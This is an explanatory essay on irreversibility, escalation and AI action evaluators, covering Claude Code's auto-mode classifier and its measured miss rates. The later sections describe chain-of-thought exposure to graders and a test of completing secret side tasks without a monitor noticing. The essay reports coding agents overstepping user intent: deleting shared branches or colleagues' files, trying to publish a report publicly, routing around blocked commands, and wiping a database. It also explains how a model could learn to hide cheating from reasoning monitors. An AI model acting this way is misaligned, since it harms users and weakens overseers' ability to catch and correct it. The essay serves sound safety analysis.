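When an act is irreversible and better information is coming, waiting can be the better choice even if acting now looks worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, introduced this idea to economics. Arrow and Fisher imagined authorities deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If the authorities wait to learn whether the forest is worth more standing, they can still log it later, but once they log it, they can't restore it. Comparing logging now with preserving the forest forever leaves out the value of being able to decide later.

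Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It equals the expected value of waiting and then choosing, minus the expected value of the best choice available now.

Suppose an AI evaluator that decides whether actions may go ahead is right 97% of the time when it approves one. A right act gains 10. Waiting for a human review costs 1 and reveals the truth, so no wrong act goes ahead. These are the average results:

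| | Act now | Wait for review |
|---|---|---|
| **An error costs 200** | 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 200 = 3.7 | 0.97 × 10 − 1 = 8.7 |
| **Someone can undo an error for 5** | 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 5 = 9.55 | 0.97 × 10 − 1 = 8.7 |

If an error causes a loss of 200, the quasi-option value is 8.7 − 3.7, or 5. A developer who compared only acting now with never acting would let the AI act, since 3.7 is more than zero, and would forgo 5 on average each time. If someone can undo an error for 5, the review loses more than it saves.

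The AI is equally accurate in both rows. Waiting is better whenever an error costs more than about 33, which is the cost of the review divided by the chance of an error. The same rule applies to escalation. Reversibility affects the decision by cutting the cost of an error from 200 to 5.

That lower cost depends on someone noticing every error in time. If unnoticed errors still cost 200, acting now is better only when people catch more than about 85% of errors while they can still be repaired. By contrast, with 200 at stake, a review would be worthwhile even if it caught only a fifth of the AI's errors, as long as it didn't block good acts.

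Waiting has no such value if nobody learns anything from it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information about the forest arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops it. AI evaluators often can't rely on information arriving this way. If a code reviewer holds back a strange-looking change, someone still has to examine it or try it out to learn whether it would have broken anything. A small, reversible trial, such as giving the change to 1% of customers, may reveal more than a long delay.

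### When waiting does lasting harm

In the table, waiting is a small, certain loss. Sunstein (2006) objects in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that every option sometimes risks irreversible harm, and that precautions can cause such harm. His 2008 paper gives the example of courts that used to presume in favour of halting projects that broke environmental law, but made an exception when a halt would itself do irreparable harm. They would not close a logging road, for instance, if closing it kept people from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests. In another essay, Sunstein concludes that trying to take precautions against every risk would be paralysing, because it would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

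AI evaluators can face the same problem. If one holds back a security fix overnight, attackers may steal data, and approving the fix later won't recover it. An agent that has to stop halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Tomašev and colleagues' rule of stopping at once when an irreversible task fails could therefore cause lasting damage itself.

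Sunstein's objection defeats the rule "if in doubt, wait", but the calculation can account for it. Suppose an error causes a loss of 200, as in the first row of the table, and waiting brings a chance of some other loss of 200. If that chance were 2.5%, waiting and acting now would be equally good, and if it were smaller, waiting would still be better. Sunstein reasons similarly about climate change. He accepts that money spent on cutting emissions often cannot be recovered, but still thinks that the irreversible losses from warming justify spending more.

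There is still an argument for giving something up to keep a choice open when one option closes off more than the other and useful information is coming. Irreversibility alone isn't enough. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody takes special precautions to protect wisdom teeth. For many of the actions that AI evaluators judge, though, one option does close off more than the other. If the AI wrongly blocks a deletion, a human can usually approve it the next day, but a deletion it wrongly approves may be impossible to undo.

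### Why trial and error fails

Sending a case to a human settles only that case, but developers also want evaluators to learn from experience so that they need less help over time. Ordinary trial and error is a poor way to learn when some errors are irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Most algorithms essentially try every kind of behaviour and keep what works.

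The usual measure of a learner's success is regret, its total shortfall compared with a reference decision-maker, and the usual goal is for average regret per case to approach zero. A learner that makes a hundred bad mistakes in its first million cases may be making good progress toward that goal. But if one of those mistakes destroyed the company, the low average doesn't make up for it.

If a single error can end everything, the chance of surviving a series of verdicts is the product of the chances of surviving each one. An evaluator with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each verdict has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 1,000 verdicts. To have a 99% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per verdict. Only verdicts that could lead to catastrophe count here, and they may be a small share of the total. If someone could instead undo each error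 for $5, the same 0.1% error rate would cost about $5 on average over the 1,000 verdicts.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent has no evidence about which is which. It has to guess, and it can't undo its choice. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it would also have nothing to reason from.

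Some definitions of regret miss this problem because they measure only whether the agent does as well as it can from its current position. An agent in Hell meets that standard because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but makes their own choices. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent doesn't, the agent's regret grows at every step.

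The same difficulty appears in planning and in simulated robots. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) defines an irreversible outcome as a set of states that the agent can't leave and that doesn't contain its goal. It proves that a planner considering only the average predicted future can't avoid such an outcome. The average can look acceptable even when one of the predicted futures is ruinous.

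In one experiment in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a simulated agent learned to steer towards a goal past an expanding area that pulled it in, and nobody reset it after a failure. At the lowest of five settings, the agent never got trapped and always reached the goal. At the next setting, its trapping rate was 0.63 and its success rate fell to 25%. A "shield" that took account of reversibility prevented trapping at that setting and raised the success rate to 50%. A filter that directed exploration towards the task was less effective, with a trapping rate of 0.47, because promising routes often passed close to the hazard. The experiment used only eight runs of a very simple task.

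### Learning by asking a mentor

In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, the agent can ask for help. For each case it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An AI evaluator acts by giving a verdict and asks by escalating. The payoff on each case is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that case, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs, and regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

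*regret* = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The goal is for total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of cases grows. The share of cases on which the agent asks should also approach zero.

In general, no algorithm can both avoid catastrophe reliably and ask the mentor for help on only a share of cases that shrinks toward zero. In the worst case, the regret of an agent that asks this rarely approaches 1, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have been certain to avoid.

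A numerical example illustrates the proof. The cases differ only in a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. The right verdict is to accept in some sections and to reject in others, and knowing it for one section reveals nothing about the rest. A wrong verdict in the middle of a section adds a 0.005% risk of catastrophe, and one near the edge adds less. An agent judges a million cases spread evenly over the range and asks for the right verdict on 1,000 of them, so it can learn the right verdict for at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the others, and it gets roughly 450,000 verdicts wrong. Each error adds little risk, but together they leave about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

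The agent could have avoided this by asking once in every section, so the proof uses more sections as the number of cases grows, enough that they always far outnumber the agent's questions.

Plaut and colleagues then show that with further assumptions, regret and the rate of asking both fall to zero. Their algorithm keeps a set of rules that the mentor might be following and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's answers. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor and uses the answer to update the weights. For each new case, it uses the weighted rules to propose a verdict, then looks for a similar earlier case where the mentor gave that verdict. If it finds one, it acts on the verdict, and if not, it asks the mentor. Learning the mentor's rule limits how many errors the agent makes, and each error can do only limited harm because the agent stays close to known cases.

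### What the guarantee assumes

The search for a similar case is useful only if similar cases call for similar treatment. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Write *x* for the present case, *x′* for an earlier one, *m*(*x*) for the mentor's verdict on *x*, and *μ*(*x*, *v*) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent gives verdict *v* on case *x*. The assumption is that for some fixed number *L*,

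|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*)

The assumption is that if the agent applies the mentor's verdict on an earlier case to the present one, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two cases. The 2025 follow-up gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar cancer risks, so advice about one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a system that compared spots only by their size in millimetres. A better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to construct such a description, but it needs a reliable way to tell how far a new case is from the old ones.

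The mentor's rule must also be simple enough to learn and belong to a set of rules that the agent knows in advance. A standard measure of the set's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can classify in every possible way. The dimension is 1 for rules of the form "reject if the risk score is above some cut-off", because no cut-off can reject the lower of two scores and accept the higher. In the impossibility example, the mentor could follow any pattern across the 10,000 sections, so the dimension is 10,000 and grows without limit as sections are added.

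A finite VC dimension is enough for the theorem if the cases come from distributions spread out enough that nobody can choose them too precisely. If an adversary can choose the exact cases, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the cut-off rules fail. The adversary could keep presenting scores between the highest known to be acceptable and the lowest known to be unacceptable, and the learner could be wrong every time. AI graders may face something similar, since training pushes a model towards answers the grader wrongly accepts.

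The follow-up extends the guarantee to agents that must do useful work as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, an agent can earn nearly as much reward per step as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when nobody can reset it after an error.

But the guarantee takes effect very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each case and *T* is the number of cases, the bound on how often the agent asks for help shrinks in proportion to *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). With ten numbers per case, the agent would need about four million times as many cases to halve the bound. A useful description of a code change would probably need far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of past cases could improve the bounds considerably.

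### Evaluators facing new kinds of cases

An AI evaluator may violate several of these assumptions when it meets a new kind of case. One is that it can recognise the case as new. The algorithm in the follow-up measures distances between cases perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The AI judge that was confidently wrong about elaborately written answers would probably not have asked for help with them.

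Local generalization can also fail. A routine delete command and a disastrous one may differ only in the name of the database. The agent in Antipov's report confused a live database with a test one in this way. A good description of the two commands would show that they are very different, but the evaluator may never see the information that distinguishes them. The theorems assume that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation. That assumption fails when an evaluator reads a command without the settings that determine which database the command will reach.

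Human mentors may not fit the model either. It assumes the mentor follows one fixed rule, but real reviewers disagree with each other and change their standards, especially when a problem is new to them. The guarantee also covers only how the agent compares with its mentor. If a human reviewer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe on each case, an agent that matches the reviewer perfectly has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 cases without one. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if none exists.

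Even a good mentor reduces an agent's need for help only if the agent learns from the mentor's answers. An evaluator will keep escalating or misjudging the same kinds of cases if the developer never feeds the reviewers' decisions back to it.

Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that has no mentor and can either act or abstain. His algorithm learns only from cases close enough to familiar ones that it can rule out a catastrophic error. If every case is far from anything the agent has seen, it has no safe way to start learning. An evaluator in that position could reject everything unfamiliar, but this would avoid irreparable harm only if the rejections caused none.

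## When an AI approves a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses reversibility to decide which actions need to be evaluated. The agent originally asked its user for approval before nearly every command or file change. In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, which lets many actions run unchecked and has an AI evaluator judge the rest. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, but in August the company began making it the default. Anthropic and outside researchers have measured how often the evaluator is wrong, and Anthropic has also measured how often people make mistakes when they approve actions themselves.

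### Three tiers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system sorts actions:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without a check. So do actions the user has specifically allowed, though auto mode suspends permissions so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.
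3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. This tier includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent prepares to delete them from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

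Sorting actions this way saves the most work if irreversible ones are rare. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude labelled 998,481 tool calls, the steps in which an agent runs a command or uses another program. It judged 0.8% of them to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

That is still about 8,000 calls, and the share of tasks with an irreversible step could be much higher than the share of calls. If irreversible calls were spread at random, 55% of tasks with 100 calls would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that figure, but Anthropic couldn't check because it couldn't link the calls into whole sessions. Claude also couldn't recognise steps that do permanent damage only in combination, like the two deletions that destroyed the shop's data, or tell whether an apparent financial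 trade was real or part of a test.

The second tier has a weakness too, since version control restores only what it has recorded. Anthropic's current documentation lists exceptions, including the folder that holds the version history, where edits go to the classifier even though the folder is inside the project. When a command could discard work that the developer hasn't yet recorded, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier, which couldn't get this information from the command alone.

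An edit can also have effects beyond the file. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks soon after its release. When agents couldn't find the usual command for a clean-up job, they often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. Of the 253 changes agents made in the test, 36.8% were edits inside the project that never reached the classifier.

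### What each error costs

A false rejection in auto mode usually leads to one retry. The agent learns of the block and looks for a safer way to continue. A false acceptance may do permanent harm. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next. If the classifier had allowed it, the leak might have been permanent.

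If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user. In March, runs with no user present ended when they reached either limit, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working without the blocked action. A few deletions, such as wiping the user's home folder, normally skip the classifier. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to approve such a deletion, and if nobody answers, Claude Code refuses it.

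The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage looks at the same information and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages in March on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

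| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can only turn a block into an approval, so it reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then under the expected-cost rule, adding the second stage is worthwhile only when missing a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as harmful as wrongly blocking a safe one. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit is about 7,800 times. A deleted branch may well do less harm than that many retries, but losing a production database would do far more.

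There are two reasons to keep the second stage anyway. One is that with only the first stage, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 actions, and the user would be back to answering prompts. The other is that Anthropic treats some of the worst cases separately. Its August announcement says the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

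The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

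When the classifier judges consent, it sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But if an agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

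### Approval fatigue

Users could instead approve every action themselves, but people who see many prompts stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this is weak evidence of fatigue because most requests are probably safe. Stronger evidence is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent ran with automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both.

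Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to prevent this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to hope that warnings alone would make people read the approval prompts.

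In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that directly compared people with auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

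Having a tired human check each command after the classifier would have added almost no protection. The classifier let 116 of the planted commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about sixteen. So the commands the classifier missed also seem to have been harder than average for people.

The testers in the experiment worked in a prepared workspace with nothing of their own to lose, and each saw only one planted command. Developers might read more carefully when their own company's data is at risk, or less carefully after months of harmless prompts. The 13.6% figure shows how badly approval can work, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

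Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, so these figures are not shares of all sessions. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves, and anyone who follows that advice will do more of their riskiest work under manual approval. That could produce a gap like this one even if the two methods were equally safe. The model's grades may also be wrong,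 particularly about what a user intended.

### When the danger depends on unstated wishes

In the August experiment, the command itself showed the danger. Many real mistakes are harder to recognise, because the command would be fine if the user had wanted it. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files it may delete. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files along with the user's own, and the evaluator approves.

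On tasks like these, the evaluators approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, and the study found no significant evidence that any of them could tell permitted actions from out-of-scope ones. Using a stronger model didn't reduce mistaken approvals in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, the stronger model appeared to help only because it refused to give a reasoned verdict, which the product treats as a block.

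Auto mode's results vary widely from test to test:

| Type of dangerous or out-of-scope action | Measured by | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks | Anthropic, March | 94% |
| Planted, clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic, August | 89% |
| Real overeager actions | Anthropic, March | 83% |
| Actions in ambiguous tasks | Yang and colleagues, November | 46% |
| Actions in ambiguous tasks, including unchecked edits | Ji and colleagues, April | 19% |

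Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, and the November figure is based on only 24 actions. Even so, auto mode does much worse when the danger depends on something the user never said. The ambiguous tasks are unusual by design, so the last two rows don't estimate auto mode's error rate in ordinary work, but they show that no single error rate can describe it.

Some of these misses may not be the evaluator's fault. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that neither the user nor any earlier output had stated. When they added the rules to the user's request, the three evaluators missed between 8% and 26% of those 132 actions, compared with 67% to 92% before, and wrongly blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in view, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The rules in the experiment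 were complete and correct, which a real user's may not be, but telling the agent whose files it may delete seems to help more than improving the evaluator.

The same study shows how sorting by reversibility can go wrong. Codex's evaluator rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 76 out-of-scope actions as having little authorisation. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation described the action as reversible, limited or small. Even when deleted files can be restored, their owner may object to the deletion.

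### Similar systems at other developers

OpenAI and Cursor, another maker of coding tools, have built similar systems. Both let commands run without review inside a sandbox, which limits the damage the commands can do. Auto mode's second tier instead relies on undoing damage afterwards. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage among the actions its evaluator should block. Trębacz and colleagues report that this evaluator caught 90.3% of constructed examples of overeager actions, a category that included irreversible operations. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of all denials, which supports Anthropic's view that a false rejection usually does little harm.

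Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a similar order of checks: a list of allowed commands, then the sandbox, then a classifier. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier is more lenient when less is at stake. It can also open files, for example to read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses.

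### The careful reviewer and the actual one

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what would happen without the classifier. In its March post, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. The August experiment compared it with people who mostly clicked through approval prompts. That comparison suits a company choosing a default for all its users, which should consider how those users actually behave. An engineer about to change a production system can choose to review each action carefully, so the comparison with careful review is more relevant there.

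People can do much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action stopped roughly 60% of the seven, compared with about 54% for automated review. These participants had practised judging examples beforehand and faced few prompts, more than a third of which were for bad actions. Anthropic's testers met one bad action in a whole session. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but together they suggest that human approval works better when prompts are few and a large share of them should be refused.

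An invented example shows why Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves. Suppose one infrastructure command in 500 is dangerous and a mistake costs $100,000. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous commands and a careful engineer misses 5%, using the engineer instead of the classifier saves an average of $24 per command, which may cover a few minutes of the engineer's time. If a mistake costs only $500, the saving is 12 cents. But if the engineer misses 86.4%, as the testers did, replacing the classifier with human approval adds about $139 to the average loss per command when a mistake costs $100,000.

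The careful engineer may also know things that the classifier doesn't, such as which files belong to a colleague or whether last night's backup worked. This knowledge helps most in ambiguous cases, where the classifier does worst, but only if the engineer reads each action before approving it.

Anthropic's advice therefore works only if people save their attention for a few actions, and some of its customers do. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checking each command himself. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Permission prompts could help people choose which actions to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that each prompt should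 show whether the user could recover from the action.

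## Errors discovered long after the verdict

Careful engineers and AI classifiers both approve some actions they should have stopped, and the chance of recovering from such a mistake depends on how soon someone discovers it. If an evaluator approves a command that wipes a live database, someone may notice within minutes because the product stops working. But if a grader rewards the wrong thing while a model is in training, the mistake may go unnoticed for months.

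### How delay multiplies harm

Suppose an evaluator gives 10,000 verdicts a day and 0.5% of them are wrong. After one day it has given 50 wrong verdicts. If nobody notices for ninety days, it has given 4,500:

*wrong verdicts* = *verdicts per day* × *error rate* × *days until discovery*

The number of wrong verdicts an evaluator gives depends as much on how long its fault goes undiscovered as on its error rate. Suppose one evaluator gives 50 wrong verdicts a day, and someone discovers and fixes its fault after a day. Another evaluator judges the same number of cases with a tenth of the error rate, so it gives 5 wrong verdicts a day. If its fault goes undiscovered for ninety days, it gives 450 wrong verdicts, nine times as many as the first.

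Harm can grow faster than the number of errors when each wrong verdict keeps doing damage until someone finds it, because the earliest errors do damage for the longest. If 50 new errors occur each day and each costs $1 a day, the total after *d* days undetected is about $25*d*². That is $2,500 after ten days and $202,500 after ninety, so a delay nine times as long causes 81 times the harm.

The clean-up also gets harder, because the 4,500 wrong verdicts are scattered among 900,000. If they share a visible pattern, a program can pick them out. Otherwise someone has to recheck everything, which at $2 a check costs $1.8 million, or $400 for each error found.

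Many repairs also have a deadline, such as the 30 days for which the online shop kept its backups. Suppose an undiscovered error is equally likely to come to light on any day, however long it has been hidden. If the average delay is *m* days, the chance of missing a 30-day deadline is *e* to the power −30/*m*. The table assumes that an error costs 5 to undo before the deadline and 200 afterwards, the same costs as in the earlier example about waiting for a review:

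| Average delay | Chance of missing the deadline | Average cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5% | 15 |
| 30 days | 37% | 77 |
| 90 days | 72% | 145 |

In that example, a review was worthwhile when an error caused a loss of more than about 33. The AI should therefore act alone if errors take an average of 10 days to discover, but wait for the review if they take 30, even though its accuracy and the repair are the same in both cases.

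Two of the most important deadlines for finding a fault in an AI model's grading are the model's release and the training of its successor. Until release, the developer can retrain the model without affecting anyone outside, but afterwards people will already have relied on its answers. If the developer has also trained a new model on the old one's outputs, the new model may have picked up the fault, as happened when OpenAI's models passed on their habit of mentioning goblins. A company that releases a model every two months and takes six months to discover a fault will ship about three affected models in that time.

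### Learning from late feedback

An evaluator that learns from its mistakes has to keep giving verdicts while it waits to find out whether earlier ones were right. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) worked out how much this delay increases regret. In their model, a learner makes a series of decisions, and the feedback on each arrives some steps later, labelled with the decision it belongs to. They measure regret against the best fixed strategy in hindsight, rather than against a mentor.

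The cost depends on how stable the world is. In a stochastic problem, the cases are independent draws from a single fixed distribution. Write *R*(*n*) for the bound on regret after *n* decisions without delay, and *G* for the largest number of decisions awaiting feedback at any one time. With delay, regret is at most

*R*(*n*) + a constant × *G*

The learner incurs extra regret because it starts out knowing little, but what it learns applies to all later cases. If *G* stays limited, the extra regret per decision therefore shrinks towards zero.

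In an adversarial problem, the cases can come in any order, including the worst possible one for the learner. Delay then multiplies regret, and the bound becomes

(*G* + 1) × *R*(*n* / (*G* + 1))

Joulani and colleagues reach this bound by running several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. A copy that has made a decision is not used again until its feedback arrives. If every copy is waiting, the learner starts a new one. Each copy therefore gets feedback on one decision before making the next, but it has to learn from scratch on a fraction of the cases. For many algorithms *R*(*n*) grows in proportion to the square root of *n*, so a learner that needs 100 copies has ten times the regret of one that needs a single copy.

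When the delay is fixed and the feedback reveals how every option would have done, no method can avoid this in the worst case. An opponent can change the right answer once per delay period, so that feedback always describes a situation that has passed. Later researchers found a better bound for "bandit" problems, in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best achievable adversarial regret, up to constant factors, as

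√(*KT*) + √*D*

where *K* is the number of options, *T* the number of decisions and *D* the sum of all the delays. Delay now has a term of its own, but that term still grows with the number of decisions.

The evaluator with 10,000 verdicts a day and a ninety-day delay has about 900,000 verdicts awaiting feedback at any time. Over a year of 3.65 million accept-or-reject verdicts, the first term is about 2,700 and the second about 1.8 million. Real cases are seldom as adversarial as the theory allows, but a bound of half the year's verdicts guarantees almost nothing. Reviewing routine code changes is probably closer to the stochastic problem, while grading in reinforcement learning is closer to the adversarial one, because the model being graded keeps changing in response to its grades.

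Both results assume that feedback eventually arrives and is correct. The adversarial result also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the decision. Evaluators often violate that assumption, since a bad change they accept may crash something within a week, while nobody may ever learn that a change they rejected was good. Neither bound protects against a single irreparable error.

### Graders that saw private reasoning

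In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed a fault in their training that had already affected released models. Current language models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and automated monitors check it for signs that a model is cheating or planning harm.

A model's written reasoning is good evidence only if graders don't reward or punish what it says. Suppose a model writes that it will fake a test result, and a grader that can see this lowers its reward. The model may learn to stop faking, or it may learn to keep faking without mentioning it. Its reasoning would look the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads it later couldn't distinguish them.

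According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026), a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error occurred only in tasks involving graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reasoning reached a preference model, an AI evaluator that scores outputs. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

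Training with the error began at least two months before Anthropic disclosed it in April, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 dates from February. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus 4.7, released later in April, had the same error in 7.8% of episodes. Anthropic had probably done most or all of that model's training before it disclosed the error. Mowshowitz also lists version 4.5 as affected, though Anthropic's April report doesn't. In December 2025, Anthropic had added a note to the documentation for Opus 4.5 saying that it still did not train on the chain of thought.

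Exposure continued at a lower rate in later models. According to Webull's summary of a report Anthropic published in August, it occurred in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls are meant to bring the rate below 0.1%.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. Training on the reasoning could have contributed to the increase, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

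### Finding the fault sooner

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic could have caught the error with little effort if someone had read 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance that 100 random ones would include none is about one in 4,000. The reader would still have needed to know that the graders weren't supposed to see the reasoning. Redwood describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as speculation.

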